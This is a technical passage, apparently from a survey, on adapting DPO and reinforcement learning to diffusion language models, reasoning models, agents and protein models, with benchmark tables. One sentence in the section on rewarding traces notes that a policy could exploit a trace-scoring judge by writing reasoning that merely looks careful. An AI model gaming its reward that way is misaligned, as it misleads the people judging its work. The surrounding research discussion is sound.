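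The team applied VRPO to LLaDA 8B Instruct, a masked diffusion model that had previously been through only pretraining and SFT. The training data was 350,000 preference pairs on writing, general knowledge, mathematics, code and other subjects. The team removed duplicates and poor samples, used a reward model to select good ones, and replaced some responses with those of more advanced models. They trained for one epoch with eight samples per estimate. This took about eight times as much computation as using one sample, but still less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining.

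The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, improved on all nine benchmarks. Its score rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval, and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. The gain on the harder MATH benchmark was only 0.4 points. On the programming test HumanEval, the score rose from 49.4 to 52.4, which is five more problems out of 164.

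The team also trained versions with different sampling settings.

| Timesteps × masks | Shared randomness | Margin variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
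| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

With shared randomness, the GSM8K score rises steadily as the variance falls, closely matching the theory. About a third of the total gain on that test came with one sample, and the rest with the extra samples.

The last row doesn't fit so well. Without shared randomness, the variance of the margin was about a thousand times higher, and the HumanEval score was its lowest. But the GSM8K score fell by less than a point, and the Arena-Hard score was its highest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent masks may give the model more varied data.

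Another possible explanation is that the logistic function keeps each pair's weight between 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of about 47, nearly every estimated margin is far from zero, so each weight is close to either 0 or 1, largely by chance. The pairs with weights near 1 still push the policy towards the preferred response. Because the weights are bounded, the gradient's variance was 10.6, lower than with a single shared sample. The variance of the margin is therefore useful for comparing similar settings, but it doesn't predict the final model's quality.

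### Learning from unpaired ratings

KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings, needs log-likelihoods that a diffusion model can't compute, as DPO does. It also needs a reference point, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which would take a great many extra passes to estimate. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, propose ELBO-KTO, which replaces each log-likelihood with its ELBO and uses the average implicit reward in the current batch as the reference point. Computing this average requires no extra passes. They prove that, of all reference points shared by a whole batch, it minimises the noise in the centred rewards.

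The substitute depends on which responses are in the batch. If nearly all of them are good, the average rises, and each good response is compared mostly with other good ones. The original reference point comes from the policy's own behaviour and does not depend on the mix of ratings.

Each training example contains one response rather than two, so it needs half as many passes as a DPO pair, and twice as many examples fit in memory, though each response takes the same amount of computation. With an AI model as the judge, LLaDA 8B Instruct trained with ELBO-KTO beat the original model in 65.9% of comparisons after training on a mixed dataset of about 14,000 ratings, and in 62.3% after training on UltraFeedback. Removing good examples from the data hurt performance more than removing bad ones. Scores on general benchmarks stayed level or improved after training on UltraFeedback.

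### Reinforcement learning with an estimated likelihood

PPO and GRPO must also use estimated likelihoods. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, tested how much the estimate matters compared with the choice of algorithm. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, to do well on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes.

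With an ELBO-based likelihood estimate and a deterministic sampler, four different policy-gradient losses all scored between 0.94 and 0.96. GRPO, the only one with clipping, scored lowest. The choice of likelihood estimate made a larger difference than the choice of loss, mainly to speed. FlowGRPO, an earlier method, adds up the log-probabilities of the steps the model took, which requires a random sampler and a record of every intermediate image, whereas the ELBO needs only the finished image. The best method reached 0.95 within 90 GPU hours and was 4.6 times as efficient as FlowGRPO.

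Most of that speed came from switching to a deterministic sampler, which needs about 10 steps per image instead of 40 but does not work with FlowGRPO's estimate. With a random sampler, ELBO training was only 1.24 times as fast as FlowGRPO. The improvement from 0.24 to 0.95 also starts from a low baseline, since the original model scores 0.63 with classifier-free guidance, the standard technique for making images follow their prompts more closely.

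The weights on different noise levels mattered too. Training was stable with equal weights and with weights that adapt to the size of the error, but unstable with the weight $(1 - t)/t$, which comes from the KL divergence between paths. That weight is 99 at $t = 0.01$, so a few nearly clean images can dominate the estimate.

For text, the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood can make training fail. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) writes the ELBO as log π(y) − D(y), where D(y) is the gap. When a response has a negative advantage, the algorithm tries to lower its ELBO, either by making the response less probable or by widening the gap. Suppose the log-likelihood is −40 and the gap is 0.5, so the ELBO is −40.5. If an update raises the log-likelihood to −39.5 and widens the gap to 3, the ELBO falls to −42.5, although the bad response has become more probable. The model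 has also become worse at denoising, so the next gradient will be less accurate.

Jiang and colleagues observed this directly in a model that writes just two letters, each A or B, for which they could calculate everything exactly. The gap grew substantially under FPO, which puts the ELBO straight into the policy gradient, and less under SPG, which uses an upper bound for responses with negative advantages.

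DiPOD addresses this by adding to each update a term that raises the ELBO of the policy's own fresh responses, whatever their reward. On average, raising the log-likelihood of the policy's own samples has no effect on the policy, so the term mostly narrows the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. Added to FPO, it raised LLaDA's accuracy from 12.5% to 75.4% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, but only from 81.5% to 83.2% on GSM8K.

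The probability ratios in PPO and GRPO are especially sensitive to these errors. If the estimated log-likelihood is off by 2, the ratio is off by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which such errors made training collapse.

### When training and generation follow different paths

The ELBO assumes random masks, but most text diffusion models first fill in the positions they are most confident about. In the "New York" example, a sampler that does this starts with "New" and produces the answer with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. A sampler that fills both positions at once produces it with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. With a random order, the probability was 0.51. The network is the same in all three cases, so even an exact likelihood for one sampler would be wrong for another.

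*Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on the partly masked texts that arose during generation. Replaying every step exactly would take about 256 passes through the model per response, so the method samples a few steps, favouring those where the model's confidence was low. In the paper's data, the model filled in over 80% of tokens with a confidence of at least 0.9. The low-confidence tokens were often connecting words in mathematics and instruction verbs in code, which can determine how the rest of the response develops.

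LLaDA2.1 reduces the problem by writing blocks of text from left to right and using diffusion only within each block, so only the order inside the blocks is uncertain. Bie and colleagues estimate the likelihood ratio by adding up contributions from the blocks. They feed the network a masked copy of the response together with a clean one, and restrict each block to the text before it, so one pass per noise level covers all the blocks. This made reinforcement learning practical for long responses and for models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. In its slower, higher-quality mode, the larger model averaged 73.5 across the benchmarks, compared with 72.4 for its predecessor. The new model had also learned to correct tokens it had already written, so the improvement can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

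Tang and colleagues' method, guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD), never treats the ELBO as a likelihood. It starts from the same kind of exact solution as DPO. For a masked diffusion model, that solution also determines how the network's predictions should change for any partly masked text. GDSD trains the network towards that target by minimising

$$\left( \log \frac{p_{\pi}(y \mid y_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid y_t)} - \psi A(y) \right)^2$$

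plus a similar term that keeps the policy near the reference model. Here $p(y \mid y_t)$ is the product of the probabilities the network gives to the hidden tokens, $A$ is the advantage, and ψ sets the strength. With ψ at 0.5, a response with an advantage of 1 should gain 0.5 in log-probability under every mask, and one with an advantage of −1 should lose 0.5. The formula leaves out a normalising constant for each masked text. Tang and colleagues also tested a version that removes the constant properly by centring the network's outputs. It did much better on the 7-billion-parameter Dream model, averaging 91.4% on Sudoku against 71.8% for the best ELBO-based method, but the results on LLaDA were mixed.

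### Treating each denoising step as an action

A policy gradient can also be computed without the response's total probability. As the model generates a response, the program can record the path it takes and compute the probability of each step. If "New" came first, the path's log-probability is log 0.6 + log 0.95, and the other path isn't needed. Over many samples, the gradients of these log-probabilities, each weighted by its response's reward, average out to the gradient of the expected reward.

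Black and colleagues used this idea for images in 2023 in a method called DDPO. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, apply it to text. The state is the partly masked response, the action is the next, less masked version, and the reward comes at the end. If $y_T$ is the fully masked response and $y_0$ the finished one, the gradient is

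$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{t+1}, x) \right]$$

This is exact, but each of the hundreds of steps needs its own pass, so Kunde and colleagues use only the few steps at which the model's predictions were most uncertain. With a fixed amount of computing time, eight steps per response gave 86.0% on GSM8K, while four and sixteen each gave 83.4%. They also treat the choice of which positions to fill as fixed, because a rule that picks the positions where the model is most confident has no useful gradient.

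The method estimates a step's advantage by comparing the final reward with the reward the model would have earned by filling in all the remaining masks at once. If filling them in at once would have failed but the finished response succeeded, the later steps mattered and get extra credit. This works well for Sudoku, where the cells already filled in largely determine the rest. It is less reliable in mathematics, where the answer may depend on reasoning the model hasn't written yet, and it sometimes lowered the score there.

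Several of these projects started from LLaDA 8B Instruct and tested responses of 256 tokens without worked examples, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 25.1% | 52.0% | 84.2% | 37.8% |
| SPG, as reported by Tang and colleagues | 88.2% | 70.7% | 85.1% | 40.0% |
| SPG with DiPOD | 97.6% | 80.1% | 84.9% | 40.0% |
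| GDSD, without centring | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 40.4% |
| Kunde and colleagues, with stepwise advantages | 94.3% | 85.2% | 84.6% | 40.4% |

The two SPG rows differ by 63 points on Sudoku, a larger gap than between any two of the newer methods. Jiang and colleagues warn that results vary substantially with the random seed, and the projects also used different generation settings. DiPOD's 72-point gain over SPG on Sudoku would be about 9 points if measured against the SPG score in the second row. All three newer methods beat both versions of SPG on Countdown, but the three are within two points of one another on the mathematics tests.

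Jiang and colleagues object that stepwise training ties the model to one sampler, when much of the appeal of text diffusion is that users can change the order and number of steps. Stepwise training also needs the path by which the model produced each response, but stored preference pairs contain only the finished responses, often written by people or other models. Offline methods such as DPO therefore still have to rely on a bound or invent a path.

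## When the answer depends on hidden steps: reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. It writes from left to right, so we can compute the exact probability of a trace together with its answer. But judges usually compare only the answers. Many traces can lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of those traces, much like a diffusion model's sum over paths.

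### An answer's probability is a sum over traces

For a prompt $x$, trace $z$ and answer $y$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a model can write only two traces for some prompt, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. It gives a particular answer with probability 0.5 after the first trace and 0.1 after the second. The answer's total probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34, so its log-likelihood is −1.08. The log-likelihood of the trace and answer together is −1.20 for the first trace and −3.22 for the second. A loss that uses one sampled trace therefore has a different value for the same answer depending on which trace the model wrote.

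There are far too many real traces to add up, so a program can instead sample some from the prompt and average the answer's probability after each one. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues explain in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the logarithm of this average is too low on average, as an ELBO is. In the example, one sampled trace gives −0.69 or −2.30, which average −1.34 over repeated draws. Using two samples raises that average to −1.20. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 32 samples for their more precise measurements. DPO would need such an estimate for both answers in every pair, under both the policy and the reference model.

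### BVPO: mixing two imperfect gradients

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, treat the DPO loss on the answers' full probabilities as the ideal and compare two substitutes for it. The usual one, the trace-based loss, applies DPO to each answer together with the single trace that produced it:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(z_w, y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_w, y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z_l, y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_l, y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

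If the reference model generated the traces, the gradient of this loss is correct on average at the first step of training. In the example, the first trace precedes 88% of the occurrences of the answer (0.30 out of 0.34), which is also its share in the gradient of the answer's log-likelihood. But any single trace gives a noisy estimate, and the average becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model.

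The other substitute is the empty-trace loss. The developer closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything in it, collects pairs of answers written this way, and applies DPO to them. This removes the noise from sampling traces but introduces a bias, because the model doesn't normally answer without reasoning. Bias-variance optimised preference optimisation (BVPO) mixes the two losses:

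$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BVPO}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{empty}}$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that mixing multiplies the variance caused by trace sampling by α², so equal weights cut it to a quarter. They also prove that with the best α, the mixture's mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) is no larger than that of either gradient alone. Suppose the gradient is a single number, the trace-based estimate is right on average with a variance of 4, and the empty-trace estimate is always off by 1. Their mean squared errors are then 4 and 1. The best α is 0.2, which gives an error of 0.8, but an α of 0.5 gives 1.25, worse than the empty-trace estimate alone. Finding the best α requires knowing the ideal gradient, which nobody can compute. The experiments used 0.5 throughout.

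The team trained three DeepSeek reasoning models that had not been through RLHF. Each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst of the five based only on their final answers. The variance ratio in the table is the variance of a response's log-probability with traces divided by the variance without them.

| Model size | Variance ratio | AlpacaEval 2 win rate: start, DPO, BVPO | Average of six maths tests: start, DPO, BVPO |
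|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.2 | 15.7%, 18.3%, 26.1% | 60.5, 61.0, 62.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.7 | 5.4%, 6.4%, 8.6% | 44.7, 47.8, 48.7 |
| 8 billion | 1.2 | 48.7%, 48.9%, 50.6% | 74.7, 75.2, 76.1 |

BVPO's largest leads over the best alternative were 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.8 on Arena-Hard, both with the 7-billion-parameter model. The Arena-Hard lead was 6.8 points with reasoning switched off and 5.1 with it on. The AlpacaEval gain was largest for the model with the noisiest traces and smallest for the one with the least noisy, as the theory predicts, but this pattern rests on only three models. BVPO training on general conversation also raised maths scores by up to 4.0 points, though ordinary DPO had achieved 3.1 of those points.

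The experiments don't establish that reduced variance caused the gains. Zhu and colleagues did not try other values of α or train on the empty-trace loss alone, so the mixture may be no better than one of its parts. BVPO also trains on a second set of pairs, and the extra data could have helped. The team measured the variance of log-probabilities, which is only indirect evidence about the variance of gradients.

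### Whether to reward the trace

A developer has to decide both what the judge reads and which tokens the loss includes. In BVPO the reward model scores only the answer, but the trace-based loss changes the probabilities of both the trace and the answer. If the model makes mistakes in a trace and corrects them before reaching a good answer, training makes the mistakes more probable along with the corrections.

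Zhu and colleagues argue for judging only the answer because traces are long and full of trial and error, and a judge might penalise a dead end that helped the model find the solution. They note that DeepSeek also based its preference rewards on answers alone. If the trace were scored, the policy could also learn to exploit that score by writing reasoning that merely looks careful.

The main argument against judging only the final answer is that wrong reasoning can reach a right answer, most obviously on a yes-or-no question. Xiong, Shi and colleagues describe a way to judge intermediate steps without human labels in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). A program samples several continuations from a given step and scores the step by the fraction that reach the known answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. This works only for problems with known answers,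 and a wrong step can still score well if the model later recovers from it.

Judging only the answer can also make the trace nearly disappear. Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded each trace by the log-probability of a reference answer given that trace. On maths problems with short answers, the traces shrank at first and then recovered. On tasks with long answers, they stayed very short, and the models did about as well as models trained by SFT without traces. Length rewards and KL penalties preserved the traces but made performance worse. This suggests that reasoning added little on those tasks, at least as measured by this reward. Judging only the answer seems a sensible default for general chat, with the steps also checked on tasks where lucky guesses are common.

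### Agents and the tokens they did not choose

An agent is a model that acts over several turns, for example by running code or searching the web. Its trajectory alternates between actions, which the model writes, and observations, which the environment returns. Because the policy doesn't generate the observations, the loss should sum log-probabilities only over the action tokens. Suppose the log ratio between the policy and the reference model is 0.8 over the agent's actions and −2.0 over a page of search results. The trajectory's implicit reward should be beta times 0.8. If the sum includes the search results, the reward becomes beta times −1.2, and training pushes the model to predict web pages.

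Xiong and colleagues masked the tool output in this way and trained models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. They sampled new solutions in rounds and labelled each one by checking its final answer. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way scored 83.9% on GSM8K, 6.4 points above its SFT version, and 51.2% on MATH, 5.1 points above. *Polar* (2026), a system for training agents by reinforcement learning, uses the same mask.

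### When the next state is random

Masking isn't enough if the environment is unpredictable. In DPO's derivation, the unknown term β log Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. For an agent, let $s_h$ be everything that has happened before action $a_h$, and let $V(s)$ be the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that a policy can expect from that point on. The reward of a whole trajectory is then

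$$u = \beta \sum_h \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} + V(s_1) + \sum_h \Big( V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big] \Big)$$

The term $V(s_1)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each observation was than average. A Python interpreter normally returns the same output for the same code, so this sum is zero and the DPO loss remains valid. With a customer or a live website, the luck term stays in the comparison, and the loss wrongly treats it as an effect of the actions.

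Suppose an agent can run a quick script or a slow, safe one. The safe script always earns a reward of 0. The quick one earns 1 if it works, which happens 80% of the time, and −10 if it crashes the server, so its average is −1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges who compare finished trajectories prefer the quick script with probability 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.00005 = 0.585. The safe script is better by 1.2 on average, but DPO fits these preferences with an implicit reward gap of 0.34 in favour of the quick one, and more labels would not correct this mistake.

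*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual penalty in the objective with one on how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. This makes the normalising term the same in every state. The paper also adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for trajectories of different lengths. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) looks for a policy that no other policy beats over whole conversations, and estimates how each turn affects the chance of winning.

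### Comparing single decisions

Labels for whole trajectories also don't show which action mattered. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own trajectory-level version of DPO. Several 2026 projects therefore compare two actions taken in the same state, where the normalising term cancels as it does for ordinary responses.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) starts from recorded expert trajectories. At each step, the current model proposes four actions, and the most probable one that differs from the expert's becomes the rejected response. Chen and Yuille keep an SFT term in the loss and write each pair of actions in varying formats, so the model learns the decision rather than the formatting. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 41.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% after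 SFT and 40.0% with online GRPO. The method never carries out the rejected action, so it may penalise an alternative that would have worked just as well.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) tests alternative decisions directly by returning the environment to the same state and labelling each decision by how its full continuation turned out, which gave 1,150 pairs. A label can still reflect luck if the environment is random. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) used only 161 pairs, taken from points where trajectories diverged. On 375 tasks, a system for guiding tool choice raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and DPO then raised it to 0.355. The most useful signal for choosing a checkpoint was whether the preferred actions' implicit reward stayed positive, which is also a check for likelihood displacement.

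### Text that splits into different tokens

Even for an ordinary left-to-right model, a training program can compute the wrong likelihood by scoring the wrong tokens. Agent software usually passes text between turns, and converting that text back into tokens may produce different tokens from those the model sampled. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "having", which a model generated as "h" and "aving" but a tokeniser later split into "hav" and "ing". If the trainer uses the new split, it may reinforce tokens that the model never sampled.

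*No More Retokenization Drift* (2025), an earlier post by the Agent Lightning team on the blog of the generation program vLLM, describes two further causes. Software that reads the model's tool calls may change their spacing, or repair invalid code and so hide the model's error from training. Different programs may also format the same conversation differently.

The probability of a text is a sum over all the ways to split it into tokens, but this sum matters much less than the sum over traces. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, cite evidence that including every split usually changes the log-likelihood by less than half a percent. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the choice of split because its gradient should use the sampled tokens.

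Dong and Qin converted responses from four models from tokens to text and back. This changed at most 5.2% of the responses and at most 0.08% of the tokens. They then deliberately split tokens to test the effect on training. Splitting about one token in 25 shifted a training update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of data did. These shifts were partly in the same direction across batches, so they might accumulate.

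When researchers split a tenth of the tokens in a training test, the model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 paired runs. Its average lead across all runs was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). The test changed tokens at over a hundred times the highest rate the researchers had found, so splitting identical text differently probably reduces accuracy only slightly in practice. Changes to the text itself may do more harm, but the experiment did not measure them.

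Reweighting the loss is unlikely to fix the problem. Dong and Qin prove for a simplified model that no choice of weights makes the updates under two different splits agree in general. It is better to keep the sampled tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends adding them to a running record and converting only the new tool output into tokens. This requires a conversation format in which adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Eighteen of the 19 model families checked met this condition, and Qwen 3 needed a one-line change.

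That fix assumes the trainer builds each prompt. If separate agent software builds the prompts from text, putting the original tokens back produces a different prompt from the one the model saw when it wrote its next response. He and colleagues therefore join consecutive turns only when the tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new training sample. Agents also summarise their history or start subagents, which splits trajectories further. In the team's coding runs, only 36% of trajectories stayed in one sample.

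Splitting a trajectory into several samples can distort the baseline in GRPO. If a successful trajectory with reward 1 is split into three samples and a failed one with reward 0 stays whole, the average reward is 0.75 per sample but 0.5 per trajectory. He et al. recommend averaging over trajectories, so that the number of samples from each trajectory doesn't affect the baseline.

### When generation and training software disagree

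Reinforcement learning systems usually generate responses with one program and train with another. Both programs use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders, and rounding makes their results differ. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens whose probability was 1 in the generation program and 0 in the training program.

Such extremes are rare, but smaller differences can also ruin training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on maths problems with REINFORCE, using either VeXact or the standard vLLM program. The training reward kept rising to 0.753 with VeXact, but with vLLM it reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter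 model, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact but eventually fell to nearly zero in one of the vLLM runs.

The earlier token probability in PPO's and GRPO's ratio can come from either the training program or the generation program. The training program's value is the wrong sampling probability, because the generation program sampled the token. Using the generation program's value corrects this, but the update still improves the policy as the training program computes it, and the improvement may not carry over to generation. In one test, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved opposite to the sign of their advantages. Estimates of KL divergence may not reveal the problem; in one run that later collapsed, they stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was falling.

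Yao and colleagues' paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposes truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's loss by a weight. The weight is the training program's probability for the token divided by the generation program's, up to a limit. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the weight is 1.2. If they are 0.1 and 0.01, the weight would be 10, but a limit of 2 reduces it to 2. In the VeXact experiments, this method came close to the results of exact matching when combined with rejecting responses whose total mismatch was too large. But the combination discards some useful responses, and its limits are hard to set without an exact run for comparison.

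Other researchers have reduced the mismatch with a number format that rounds more finely. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the trainer can reuse the routing choices made during generation. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates exact matching for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Exact matching removes the mismatch but slows generation, because it rules out some optimisations.

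Offline DPO is less exposed to these faults because it generates nothing during training, but the policy and the reference model must still score the same tokens with the same software. A consistent difference of 0.001 in log probability per token would add 10 to the log ratio of a 10,000-token trace, which adds 1 to the implicit reward when beta is 0.1. Developers can check for this before the first update, when the two models are identical and every margin should be zero.

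## Applying preference training to proteins, molecules, recommendations and robots

DPO's derivation assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the KL-penalised objective is the right goal, that the policy can represent the best answer, that the data cover the relevant outputs, and that exact likelihoods can be computed for both the policy and the reference model. Outside ordinary language models, different assumptions fail in different fields. The problems often start with the labels, because they come from a laboratory instrument, a computer program or a record of clicks instead of a judge.

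### Proteins: pairs built from measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, and a protein language model treats each of the 20 common kinds as a token. Engineers usually start from a natural protein, the wild type, and look for variants that improve a measurable property, such as the ability to stay folded at a higher temperature. They measure this property in each variant with a laboratory test, or assay. To use DPO, researchers pair the variants and label the one with the better result in each pair as preferred.

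Labels made this way can't form a cycle, because each sequence has a single number. But the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap between two options from how often the weaker one wins, so it also needs the weaker one to win sometimes. With one measurement per variant, the higher number always wins, so a variant that stays folded up to 60.0 °C beats one that reaches 59.9 °C as decisively as it beats one that reaches 45 °C.

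Some of the small gaps are only noise. Suppose repeated measurements of the same variant have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If two variants truly differ by 0.2 °C, measuring each one once will put them in the wrong order 39% of the time. If they differ by 2 °C, this happens only 0.2% of the time. The errors are also correlated, because a variant that was measured too high will wrongly win many of its close comparisons.

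The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of variants. Researchers can make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs from $n$ variants, so 462 variants give 106,491 pairs and 1,833 give about 1.7 million. The extra pairs require more computation but add no new measurements.

The measured variants also rarely come from the reference model, so the model may give them very low probabilities. In *g-DPO*, Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune the model on evolutionary relatives of the wild type, without using any assay results. This serves much the same purpose as fine-tuning a language model on the preferred responses before DPO.

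Other projects take their preference pairs from databases. In *Enhancing Safe and Controllable Protein Generation via Knowledge Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) wanted to make a model less likely to generate harmful proteins, so they paired known toxins and antigens with benign proteins that have related functions and labelled the benign ones as preferred. Their loss leaves out the reference model, so it has no KL penalty to keep the policy close to natural proteins.

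### Scoring a protein with a model that fills in gaps

Some protein models, such as ProGen2, generate sequences from left to right and can compute their exact likelihoods. Others, such as the widely used ESM-2, learn by predicting hidden residues from the visible ones on both sides. Multiplying their predictions doesn't give the probability of a whole sequence, because each prediction depends on all the other residues.

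The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood. A program hides one residue at a time, records the log-probability that the model gives to the correct one, and adds up the results:

$$\text{PLL}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid \text{all the other residues of } y)$$

If a two-residue protein is always either AA or GG, with equal probability, then knowing one residue determines the other. Both terms of the pseudo-log-likelihood are therefore log 1 = 0, so AA and GG each have a pseudo-likelihood of 1, although their true probabilities are 0.5. Pseudo-likelihoods don't have to add up to one, and unlike the ELBO, they can be above or below the true value. In DPO, the error cancels only if it is the same for the policy and the reference model.

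They are also slow to compute, because each residue needs its own pass. A DPO pair of 250-residue proteins takes 1,000 passes (two sequences × two models × 250 positions), compared with four for a left-to-right model. *How to make the most of your masked language model* (2026) describes the computation as growing with the cube of the sequence length instead of the square. One shortcut is to leave every residue visible and read all the predictions from a single pass. *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (2024) presents a method that learns to estimate the predictions the model would make with each residue hidden, using its internal representation of the full sequence, also in one pass.

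ProteinMPNN, another common model, designs a sequence to fit a given three-dimensional backbone and can generate the residues in any order. The probability of generating a sequence in one particular order can be computed exactly, but the sequence's total probability depends on every possible order, as it does for masked diffusion models. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) applies DPO to ProteinMPNN, using the backbone as the prompt. *Preference-based Antibody Expression Ranking* (2026) uses no prompt, so DPO can compare any two antibodies.

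### g-DPO: fewer pairs and shared passes

Ferragu and colleagues reduced the number of pairs and the computation per pair. Two variants of the same wild type usually differ at only a few positions. Their program masks those positions together, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probabilities of each variant's residues there. The other positions are identical, so the program can ignore them. Four variants that share a mask give six pairs from one pass.

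The shortcut treats the masked residues as independent. In the two-residue example, masking both positions gives A and G a probability of 0.5 each, so AA, GG, AG and GA all get a probability of 0.25, although the last two never occur. Within a group, a variant's score is a sum of separate contributions from the masked positions, so the model can't learn directly from comparisons in that group that two of the masked mutations work only in combination. This weakens one of the reasons Ferragu and colleagues give for comparing close relatives, which is that such comparisons capture interactions between mutations.

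Keeping the masks small limits the problem. The clustering program begins with every variant in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the fewest differing positions. It stops when the mask would cover more than 30% of the protein. Training then compares only variants in the same cluster, which removes many of the pairs.

The team tested g-DPO with the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. The table gives the training time on one GPU.

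| Protein and property | Variants | Possible pairs | DPO | g-DPO | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody fragment against the COVID-19 virus, heat stability | 462 | 106,491 | 3 h 4 min | 1 h 49 min | 1.7× |
| Same fragment, larger dataset | 1,833 | 1,679,028 | 7 h 22 min | 1 h 22 min | 5.4× |
| Fragment of the cancer drug trastuzumab, expression | 76 | 2,850 | 1 h 0 min | 19 min | 3.2× |
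| Haloalkane dehalogenase (an enzyme), heat stability | 474 | 112,101 | 7 h 14 min | 2 h 28 min | 2.9× |

The largest dataset had the largest speed-up and the smallest had the second largest, so the speed-up depends on how the mutations are spread over the protein as well as on the number of variants.

DPO and g-DPO both ranked held-out variants better than the reference model did. The abstract calls their performance "statistically indistinguishable", but the appendix reports significant differences in the predicted quality of the generated sequences for all three proteins. These differences were small: the largest gap between the two methods' cumulative distributions was 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.17 to 0.57 between each method and the reference model. The team also made some of the designs for two of the proteins in the laboratory and found no significant difference between the methods.

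Both parts of the method are needed. Grouping without clustering made the masks too large and hurt performance, and clusters much tighter than the 30% setting discarded useful comparisons.

### Guiding a generator instead of retraining it

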